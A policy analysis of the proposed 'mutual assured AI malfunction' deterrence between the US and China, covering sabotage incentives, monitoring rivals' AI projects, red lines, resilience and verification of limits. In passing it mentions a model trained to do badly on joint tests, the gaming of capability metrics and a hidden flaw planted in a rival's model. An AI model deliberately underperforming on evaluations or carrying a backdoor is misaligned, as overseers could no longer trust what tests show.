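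The first figure is also a forecast of what Chinese leaders will come to believe, and their public statements in 2026 do not show that they believe it yet. Even if they did, they might not attack. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, suggests that China could be content for the Americans to reach AGI first if it expected to copy the technology and use it better. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control a private company's AGI. Sabotage could then do more harm than good, while espionage would remain a priority.

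### Would the threat make the leader stop?

Even if sabotage would benefit the follower, the threat of it may not deter the leader. In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, a RAND commentary published within days of the original proposal, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) pointed out that a state that stops its AI programme is about as badly off as one whose programme a rival destroys, since both lose the programme. A threatened state might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails.

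Suppose the leader values superintelligence at 100 and its existing AI programme at 10. If the leader races, it gains 100 when sabotage fails and suffers a loss when sabotage works.

| Chance that sabotage works | Loss if it works | Loss from stopping | Expected value of racing | Does the leader stop? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10 | 10 | 12 | No |
| 95% | 10 | 10 | −4.5 | No |
| 80% | 40 | 10 | −12 | Yes |
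| 80% | 10 | 2 | 12 | No |
| 95% | 10 | 2 | −4.5 | Yes |

In the first two rows, the leader races no matter how likely the sabotage is to work, because the worst outcome of racing is no worse than stopping. In the third row, the threat deters the leader, but only because the attacker would also destroy something else worth 30.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of superintelligence, makes the same point in David Abecassis's *Refining MAIM* (2025). The paper uses a standard distinction from deterrence theory. Deterrence by denial convinces a state that its plan will fail, while deterrence by punishment convinces it that it will suffer even if the plan succeeds. MAIM starts out as denial, but if sabotage can't guarantee failure, the attacker has to threaten punishment as well, which makes a wider war more likely.

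Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without preventing superintelligence. States could reserve their most serious threats for the riskiest methods and let other AI work continue. As the last two rows of the table show, if the leader only has to give up one dangerous method, and so loses 2 instead of 10, the threat can work without extra punishment. But sabotage would then have to succeed about 93% of the time, which is a very demanding standard for an operation that nobody has tried.

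A deal would help more, because if the follower also agreed to hold back, the leader would gain some safety by stopping. Delaney thinks a China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI too.

### Can a rival see the race in time?

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), by Jason Ross Arnold, gives the fullest account of how hard it would be to monitor a rival's progress. Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to observe, but better algorithms and new model designs may matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model, which required much less infrastructure than comparable American models, surprised senior American officials in January 2025. Progress may also come in sudden bursts, at any of a dozen or more American labs. Spying to monitor progress looks exactly like spying to steal technology, so each side may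 treat the other's monitoring as part of the race.

Rendall and colleagues add that nobody can count AI the way they count planes or missiles, and that measures of what a model can do are often wrong. Two governments could look at the same evidence and disagree about who is ahead.

False alarms could be common. Suppose one in twenty of the projects a state watches is a real bid for dominance, and its intelligence services flag 90% of the real bids and 10% of the harmless projects. Only about 32% of the flagged projects would be real bids. In the earlier example, sabotage was worthwhile whenever p was above 20%, so if every real bid would succeed, the state should attack each project it flags, even though about two thirds of its attacks would hit projects that threatened nobody.

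Hendrycks and Khoja answer that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They think the threat of sabotage could help by giving states a reason to accept inspections. MIRI finds this circular, because to get inspections a state would have to threaten an attack over activity it could not see without them. The state could instead threaten other targets, such as data centres doing ordinary work, but its rival would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

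The reply is right that governments would be afraid without a doctrine. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want international norms to become more accepting of sabotage, which would reduce the harm an attacker expects from retaliation. If C fell from 10 to 5 in the example, a state would attack when it saw a 10% chance of a decisive lead, instead of 20%. Making sabotage more acceptable without first making projects easier to observe would therefore produce more mistaken attacks.

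### Did projects become harder to observe in 2026?

Outsiders can find the largest data centres. But when Epoch AI used satellite images to estimate the capacity of Huawei's Inner Mongolia campus, its highest estimate was about four times its lowest, and the images could not show what the chips were doing. A data centre where AI systems are designing their successors may look the same from space as one that is answering customers' questions.

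Algorithmic progress makes the size of a data centre a less reliable guide to a project's capability. Suppose a state decided that any project with 100,000 chips was dangerous. At the sixfold yearly improvement Ho and colleagues estimated, an equally capable project would need only about 17,000 of the same chips a year later, and fewer than 3,000 the year after that.

This matters most for a state trying to stop a rival from catching up, or from running a small secret project. A country racing to stay ahead would still want as many chips as it could get, because better algorithms make each chip more useful. Its largest data centres would remain the best place to look for signs of a bid for dominance.

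How much warning a rival gets also depends on the kind of training. A large first training run takes months and a lot of equipment. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that if a small amount of further training could push an existing model past a dangerous threshold, other countries might have no chance to notice and intervene.

Unreleased models are also hard to monitor. Before the cryptography announcement of December 2026, a Chinese agency would have had to spy on the companies or the US government to learn what the models involved could do. If developers keep more of their best models to themselves, MAIM will depend less on satellites and more on spies inside the labs.

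China may have an advantage here. AI Frontiers notes that Western labs have been easier to penetrate than Chinese ones, which work closely with a state that faces few limits on watching its own citizens. The United States can learn something from the models Chinese companies publish, but these don't show what the companies have kept back.

### Which act would cross the line?

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, compare MAIM with MAD on seven points. They find that MAIM lacks the obvious red line of nuclear deterrence, where a launched missile is hard to confuse with anything else. They find that it also lacks clear warning of an attack, clear evidence of who is responsible, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure about the other three points: whether the ability to retaliate would survive a first strike, whether retaliation would succeed,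 and whether people would keep control of the technology.

Hendrycks has proposed drawing a red line at a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing AI research without people. He and his co-authors call this an "intelligence recursion", as opposed to today's AI-assisted research.

A threshold for sabotage is hard to set because AI can take over research gradually. If AI does 60% of a lab's research this year, 80% next year and 95% the year after, no single step looks like a bid for world domination. Strategists call this "salami slicing". Naming a percentage as the threshold would not help much, because the developers themselves might disagree about how to measure it.

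MIRI adds that waiting until full automation to react may be too late. Some researchers think a recursion could reach superintelligence in days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years, which would leave time for sabotage. In case they are wrong, they suggest using the same inspections to enforce an earlier line.

They also argue that a red line doesn't have to be precise. The United States has hinted that it might use nuclear weapons in response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack. It has never said how destructive the attack would have to be, yet no rival has shut down the American power grid. Delaney similarly points out that nobody has defined exactly what a Russian aircraft would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew nothing would happen.

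The power grid example also supports MIRI's argument, though. The threat may have discouraged China from causing a blackout, but it has not kept Volt Typhoon's hackers out of American utilities. Vague threats seem better at preventing a dramatic final act than the preparations for it. With AI, a rival might have to stop the preparations, since the final step could be very fast.

MIRI would prefer a much earlier line, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. These are easier to monitor, and an earlier line would leave more time to respond if someone crossed it. But governments would then have to give up many of the ordinary benefits of advanced AI too, and American policy is to build more data centres as fast as possible.

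Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, doubts there will be a decisive moment. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others. That would make a red line almost impossible to draw, but it would also weaken the case for sabotage, because no single step would give one country control over the others. Mazarr concedes that leaders who wrongly expected a sudden change could still attack.

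### Is delay enough?

MIRI also expects sabotage to slow an AI project without ending it, partly because a company could limit the damage from malware by switching off machines before it spread. In the tabletop exercises Abecassis had seen, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's AI projects, and both projects continued more slowly.

The cost of repeated attacks adds up. In the earlier sabotage example, a state nine months behind needed five successful attacks, each worth two months. Suppose each has an 80% chance of success and the state gives up after the first failure. It then has a 33% chance of completing all five and will carry out 3.4 attacks on average. If L is 100 and each attack has an expected cost of 10, the campaign costs about 34 and gains at most 33. It would not be worthwhile even if the rival were certain to win without it. If each attack costs only 2,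 which might be realistic for covert sabotage, the campaign is worthwhile once p is above about 20%.

Delay is part of Hendrycks and Khoja's plan. They hope MAIM will hold for some years, until states can agree on something easier to verify. They compare it to American attacks on Iran's nuclear programme rather than to nuclear retaliation, so they think much of Wildeford and Delaney's comparison with MAD misses the point. MAIM does not require anyone to prove who carried out an attack, because the prospect of losing a project to an unknown saboteur could deter whoever is leading the race.

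The Iranian comparison is not very encouraging. Years of sabotage ended in open bombing, and Iran had no nuclear weapons with which to respond.

Sabotage might still have effects after the damage is repaired. Delaney suggests that China could insert a hidden flaw into an American model, or merely claim to have done so. The United States might then hesitate to trust the model with weapons or military planning, which would make it harder to turn a technical lead into a decisive one. A false claim would be easy to make, but the Americans might not believe it.

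### Hidden and hardened projects

Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might refuse to accept MAIM. It could put data centres underground, spread training across many sites, conceal its progress and promise massive retaliation for any attack. They consider this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. The strategy would also keep open the possibility of an outright American victory.

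Hendrycks and Khoja reply that protecting a project on this scale would slow it down and reveal what its government was planning. They say a country that protected its project and refused to negotiate would give its rivals "ample confirmation" of hostile intent. But companies also have ordinary reasons to improve their security, such as keeping out criminals and commercial spies. These defenses would also make a lab harder for a foreign government to sabotage, and that government might not be able to tell why the lab had adopted them.

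According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, for the threat of sabotage to work, security at the main AI projects would have to be strong enough to keep their models from terrorists and criminals, yet weak enough for rival governments to watch the work and disrupt it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want both, since their strategy also aims to stop dangerous AI from spreading. The gap between the two levels of security may be narrow, and it could disappear as AI gives ordinary criminals some of the hacking skills that only states used to have.

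If the main projects became secure against hackers and saboteurs, the danger could increase. *Against racing to AGI* argues that rivals could then threaten them only with missiles. A government might also hit the wrong target if its rival's secrecy misled it about which data centre was training the most advanced model. The best argument for the MAIM proposal to limit protection is that it keeps hacking and sabotage available as alternatives to missile strikes. But an American president would probably struggle to persuade Congress to leave the country's most valuable technology open to Chinese hackers.

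RAND researchers Frelinger and Mueller (2026) recommend the opposite approach in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. They propose making the American AI industry resilient enough to withstand an attack.

### Would anyone carry out the threat?

Rehman and colleagues think a MAIM threat is not credible at its upper end. According to Mazarr's later summary of their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. A country that reached superintelligence before the attack might also be able to block it.

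The first of these claims may overstate how much an attacker would have to destroy. An attacker could set back one project that depended on a few very large sites without destroying every target. The Gulf attacks showed that a few drones can close data centres for months. But the developer could move its work to other sites, and the attacker would already have bombed a nuclear-armed state. A limited strike carries much of the danger of a large one and is less likely to succeed.

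Even a cyberattack could be dangerous for the saboteur. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American nuclear policy review, which left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A Chinese government might rather risk American dominance than test that policy. If American leaders expected this, they would ignore the threat of sabotage and keep racing.

Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the ladder to make the threat believable. A state would begin with something small, and each further step would show that it was serious. This is sensible, but a small first step can also make the threat less believable. If China degraded one training run and then hesitated, American officials might conclude that it was afraid to go further. Delaney notes that China has issued many "final warnings" that came to nothing.

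Mazarr's more basic objection is that MAD kept the peace because neither side could gain by attacking first, whereas MAIM requires both sides to be ready to attack first. He and his RAND colleagues feared "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror", in which each government studied the other's research for signs of a breakthrough and could easily misread them. Hendrycks and Khoja would say that superintelligence creates this fear by itself, and that discussing the threats openly is safer than leaving each side to guess. Their case is stronger for discussion than for threats, because governments can explain what worries them, and even exchange inspectors, without threatening to sabotage each other.

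### Have governments adopted the idea?

There is little sign that either government has. Mazarr, writing after Hendrycks and Khoja's reply, found that American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, with no decisive defeat approaching. Chinese officials' public statements in 2026 are consistent with this.

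American policy also conflicts with MAIM's central bargain, which requires each country to accept that it cannot safely try for dominance. Official American policy is to stay dominant in AI. The CNAS proposal to rehearse action against a Chinese AGI project is closer to MAIM, but it came from a think tank and envisaged preparing for an attack without accepting that China might do the same. The planned US-China channel for reporting AI incidents would provide a little of the communication Hendrycks and colleagues want, but it is not meant for exchanging threats.

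Either government could be preparing sabotage in secret. Intelligence agencies routinely look for weaknesses in a rival's technology, and Hendrycks and Khoja assume they already do this with AI. But secret preparations cannot deter anyone. *Against racing to AGI* notes that MAIM works only if the leaders of both countries already believe in it, and that a government that has never heard the threat, or thinks superintelligence is a fantasy, would have no reason to slow down.

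## What could lower the risk without threats of attack?

A government can lower the risk on its own by making its AI industry harder to damage. Reassuring a rival or agreeing on limits could lower it further, but both depend on promises that the rival can check. By early December 2026, the United States and China had agreed to talk about AI and to warn each other of serious incidents, but neither had publicly accepted a limit on how capable its models may become.

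### Making an attack less useful

In nuclear strategy, a force that can ride out an attack gives the enemy little reason to strike first. Frelinger and Mueller apply this idea to AI in their AGI Rideout strategy. They want the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop defences against a rival's AI-enabled weapons. They think these measures would be useful however the race turns out, and they are not trying to win it or slow it down.

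Spare American data centres and well-guarded copies of models would make Chinese sabotage less likely to succeed. In the earlier sabotage example, a state that saw a 50% chance of its rival gaining a decisive lead would attack if sabotage had more than a 20% chance of working, and these protections could push China's chance below that. American defences against AI-enabled weapons would reduce America's own reason to attack, because falling behind would be less dangerous. If the loss from falling behind dropped from 100 to 30, sabotage would need a 67% chance of working to be worthwhile. China would need similar defences to become less afraid of an American lead.

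Karl Mueller, in his chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, adds that most protective measures should not alarm a rival much, because they give a country little extra power to attack. The main obstacle is that they require sacrifices from companies. A lab that kept a tenth of its chips in reserve would have a tenth less computing power for research and customers. Mueller expects companies to resist unless they are convinced of the danger. The UAE, for example, began redesigning its main AI campus only after Iran had bombed data centres there.

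Stockpiles are cheap before a crisis and expensive during one, as the yttrium shortage showed. New suppliers take longer to arrange. In December 2025 the United States launched Pax Silica, an agreement with friendly countries to build AI supply chains that do not depend on China. Byrappa, Buzna and Kováts, in *Pax Silica*, a study for the Hungarian Institute of International Affairs, list twelve members in early 2026, including Japan, South Korea, India and Australia. The UAE and Qatar contribute mainly money. Taiwan and the Netherlands took part without signing, which leaves large gaps:

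| Who led in early 2026 | Stages of the supply chain |
|---|---|
| Pax Silica members | Speciality chemicals, chip design, design software, memory |
| Taiwan or the Netherlands | Advanced chips, advanced packaging, chipmaking machines |
| China | Mining, refining, older types of chip, assembly and testing, final assembly of electronics |

Refining is the hardest gap to close, since China processes 85% to 90% of the world's rare earths. Byrappa and colleagues also warn that investors will hesitate unless they trust the members to stay in the agreement through price shocks and pressure from non-member countries.

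### Does independence remove a reason for peace?

The trade dispute of autumn 2025 ended partly because the United States and China each had something the other needed. If the United States no longer needed Chinese minerals, it could tighten chip controls with less fear of retaliation, and China might look for leverage elsewhere, such as in cyberattacks or pressure on Taiwan. A state that depended less on its rival would also expect less harm from retaliation, so it might turn to sabotage even when it was less sure that the rival was about to win.

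But dependence can also lead to war. Japan attacked in 1941 partly because it depended on American oil, and Britain and Germany fought in 1914 despite trading heavily with each other. The worst consequence of a war between nuclear powers is nuclear retaliation, and a new refinery would not remove that threat. Independence therefore seems more likely to encourage export controls and cyberattacks than war.

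A country can limit this side effect by building up stocks and finding second suppliers while continuing to trade. It would then survive a cutoff, but would still lose trade by provoking one. This is roughly what the US government says it wants. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November 2026 that the United States did not want to decouple from China, adding "We just need to de-risk" (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). China is also trying to reduce its dependence on the United States. Bessent said it was ordering few of the Nvidia H200 chips it could buy under licence because it was trying to build its own.

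### Reassuring a rival

Mazarr proposes roughly the opposite of MAIM. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. They would cooperate against shared dangers, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons, and the United States would show restraint in using new AI capabilities. Because Mazarr accepts that the two governments do not trust each other enough for promises to solve the problem, he adds better intelligence, continued investment in AI and, above all, resilience. He calls the combination Resilient Equilibrium.

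The promises would face the commitment problem, since a pledge not to exploit a lead is hardest to believe once the lead is large. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually, so that neither country ever gains much by suddenly breaking its word. If he is wrong, the pledge would fail when it mattered most. His call for the United States to be more transparent also conflicts with his proposal that it hide and disperse parts of its AI infrastructure, which Beijing could take for a secret project.

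Mueller writes that foreign governments pay more attention to a state's actions than to its words, that reputations change slowly, and that rewards work best if they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. A steady supply of AI chips could be such a reward, but it would also help China catch up. Mueller advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI could do for its armed forces, though he notes that AI companies have strong reasons to exaggerate in order to attract investment.

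Advance notice of large projects could prevent some false alarms. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to tell each other at least 24 hours before launching a long-range ballistic missile, so that neither would mistake a test for an attack. A similar rule for AI could require notice of any training run above a certain size. In the earlier example of a state monitoring its rival's projects, 95 of every 1,000 projects would be harmless but look like a bid for dominance. If notices and visits cleared three quarters of those, about 24 would remain. A government planning a real bid would not give notice, so its rival would still need spies.

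### What did Trump and Xi agree?

Trump and Xi discussed AI guardrails in Beijing in May 2026 but signed nothing (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In Washington in September, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House called it a "Super Intelligence" dialogue, while the Chinese government's statement called it an AI dialogue (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). The two sides also planned to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News (*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026).

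The incident channel is the most useful of these steps, but its rules are vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, pointed out that nobody had explained which incidents would be serious enough to report. In mid-November, officials still had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A hotline also fails if one side won't answer, as in February 2023, when China's defence minister declined a call from the American defence secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon.

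Before the next meeting, in Shenzhen, Bessent said the dialogue would include exchanging methods for testing advanced models before release (*US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Sharing these methods could build some trust without revealing how either side trains its models.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. He first said the agreement covered "any military decisions", then that it barred autonomy for "major military actions", which is much narrower. In 2024 President Biden and Xi had already agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons. The new pledge could make an accidental war less likely, but it would not rule out a preventive attack, which would normally be a human decision.

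BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the US and Chinese leaders agreed on basic guardrails for AI safety. Trump said they had talked about superintelligence without specifically defining it. They were due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### When would both countries hold back?

*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), models two countries that each choose whether to develop AGI at a normal pace or go faster by spending less on safety. The first to reach AGI gets A and the other gets B. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of being first. If only one goes faster, the careful country's chance falls to x. If either goes faster, both lose c, the expected harm from accidents, misuse or conflict.

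Suppose A is 100, B is 20 and x is 20%. A country's expected payoff is then:

| Its choice | Its rival's choice | If c is 10 | If c is 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 60 | 60 |
| Fast | Careful | 74 | 54 |
| Careful | Fast | 26 | 6 |
| Fast | Fast | 50 | 30 |

When c is 10, going fast is better whatever the rival does. Both countries therefore go fast and get 50 each, although they would have got 60 each by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. When c is 30, each country does best by matching its rival, so both being careful is stable, but so is both going fast. In general, neither country gains by breaking a careful arrangement if

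c > (0.5 − x) × (A − B)

In this example, the right-hand side is 24.

Even with c at 30, a country needs a lot of trust to be careful. It gains 6 if its rival is careful too, but loses 24 if its rival goes fast. It should be careful only if it thinks its rival is more than 80% likely to do the same. Abraham and colleagues conclude that cooperation needs reliable ways to check what the other side is doing.

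Sharing the benefits would also help. If the winner gave 25 of its 100 to the loser, the gap between them would shrink from 80 to 30, and restraint could hold even with c at 10. But the loser would have to trust a country that had just gained AGI to share as promised.

In another version of the model, the countries choose again in each round until AGI arrives, and if one cheats, both go fast from then on. Ignoring profits along the way, a country that cheats loses 10 in any case and gains 24 if AGI arrives before its rival responds. Restraint therefore holds if the chance of AGI arriving in a single round is below about 42%.

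A round here is the time inspectors need to catch cheating, say six months. If AGI has a 5% chance of arriving each month, the chance that it arrives within that time is about 26%, which is low enough for the deal to hold. At 10% a month, the chance is 47%, and the deal fails unless inspectors can catch cheating within five months. An agreement would therefore be easiest to keep while AGI still seemed fairly far off.

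The model assumes that both governments see the same risks and rewards. A government that thinks c is 30 can't rely on restraint from one that thinks it is 10. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) finds that risks that build up over time could also make cooperation possible, but governments would still have to recognise them.

### How could anyone check compliance?

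What inspectors would need to see depends on what an agreement limits:

| Limit on | How to check it | How to cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in one data centre | Sales records, satellite images and visits | Smuggle chips or hide a site |
| Computing used to train a model | Tamper-resistant records kept by the chips | Use unregistered chips |
| What a model can do | Joint tests | Withhold the best model or train it to do badly |
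| Military use | Markers in the software or separate hardware | Remove the marker |

Inspectors would not have to examine every registered chip. If 5% of them had taken part in a forbidden training run, a random sample of 60 would include at least one of those about 95% of the time. Unregistered chips are a harder problem. Better algorithms are also a problem, because governments would have to keep lowering any limit on computing as algorithms improved.

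Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, who also contributed to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, think direct limits on AI are unworkable because inspections would reveal too much. Inspectors who examined a model's algorithms and training data could learn military and commercial secrets, since the armed forces and ordinary companies use much the same technology. Inspectors at a nuclear power station, by contrast, learn little about a country's tanks or aircraft. The objection is strongest for limits on what models can do and weaker for limits on chips, since counting chips reveals much less.

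### Would an AI cartel work?

Vaynman and Volpe propose an "AI cartel", a small group of leading states and companies that would keep military AI recognisably different from civilian AI. Members might put verifiable markers in military systems, run those systems on special hardware and require them to give reasons people can follow. Regular audits would check whether members complied, and countries outside the group would have to accept the same rules to buy advanced military AI.

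Long-range missiles and space rockets are a precedent. In the 1960s the United States and the Soviet Union deployed both in much the same way. By the 1970s they kept missiles in hardened underground silos and launched satellites from above ground. They did this for practical reasons, but it let outsiders tell the two apart and made missiles easier to count.

Companies might join because governments are large customers, or because they fear losing markets if they stay out. American chemical companies could have lost $600 million a year by remaining outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. Governments could also provide inspection and enforcement that companies could not afford themselves.

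But Vaynman and Volpe say the cartel would work only if cheating brought a small, brief advantage and the first state to reach AGI could not eliminate its adversaries. It would therefore suit a world of brief leads, where a preventive attack is unlikely anyway. They also expect breakthroughs to be fairly visible because companies lead the research. That assumption looks weaker after the cryptography findings of December 2026, which came from unreleased models.

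No such cartel exists, and the American military's reported use of Claude in the war with Iran is the kind of mixing it would try to prevent.

### Limits proposed in November 2026

On 9 November, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. They promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents, but set no deadlines or common limits on risk, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). The United States and China did not sign, so the Paris Call does little to restrain the race between them.

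On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for the world to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight (Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). The framework would include both rivals, but the UN cannot make either accept inspections.

A week later, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A lab would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits would change over time. They suggested using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text (The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). Anthropic's Jared Kaplan offered to collaborate but objected that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to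 game. Gaming would be a bigger problem between rival states, because each would have to let the other test its unreleased models.

### Would slowing down let a less careful rival win?

Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. After the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent called a technological lead the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said people were using in cyberattacks. On this view, a country that slows down for safety lets a less careful rival get AGI first.

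The RAND model supports this as an argument against slowing down alone. With c at 10, a careful country facing a fast rival gets 26, but it would get 50 by going fast too. In the model, though, both countries start level. American labs are probably six to nine months ahead, so they might be able to spend three months on safety work and still be first. This would be risky because Chinese labs could use the time to copy American methods, and nobody outside those labs knows exactly what they have held back.

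The argument is much weaker against limits that both countries accept and can check, since the rival would have to slow down too. It also assumes that American labs are more careful. A Chinese official could cite the American models that reached real-world systems during security tests as a reason for China to win the race.
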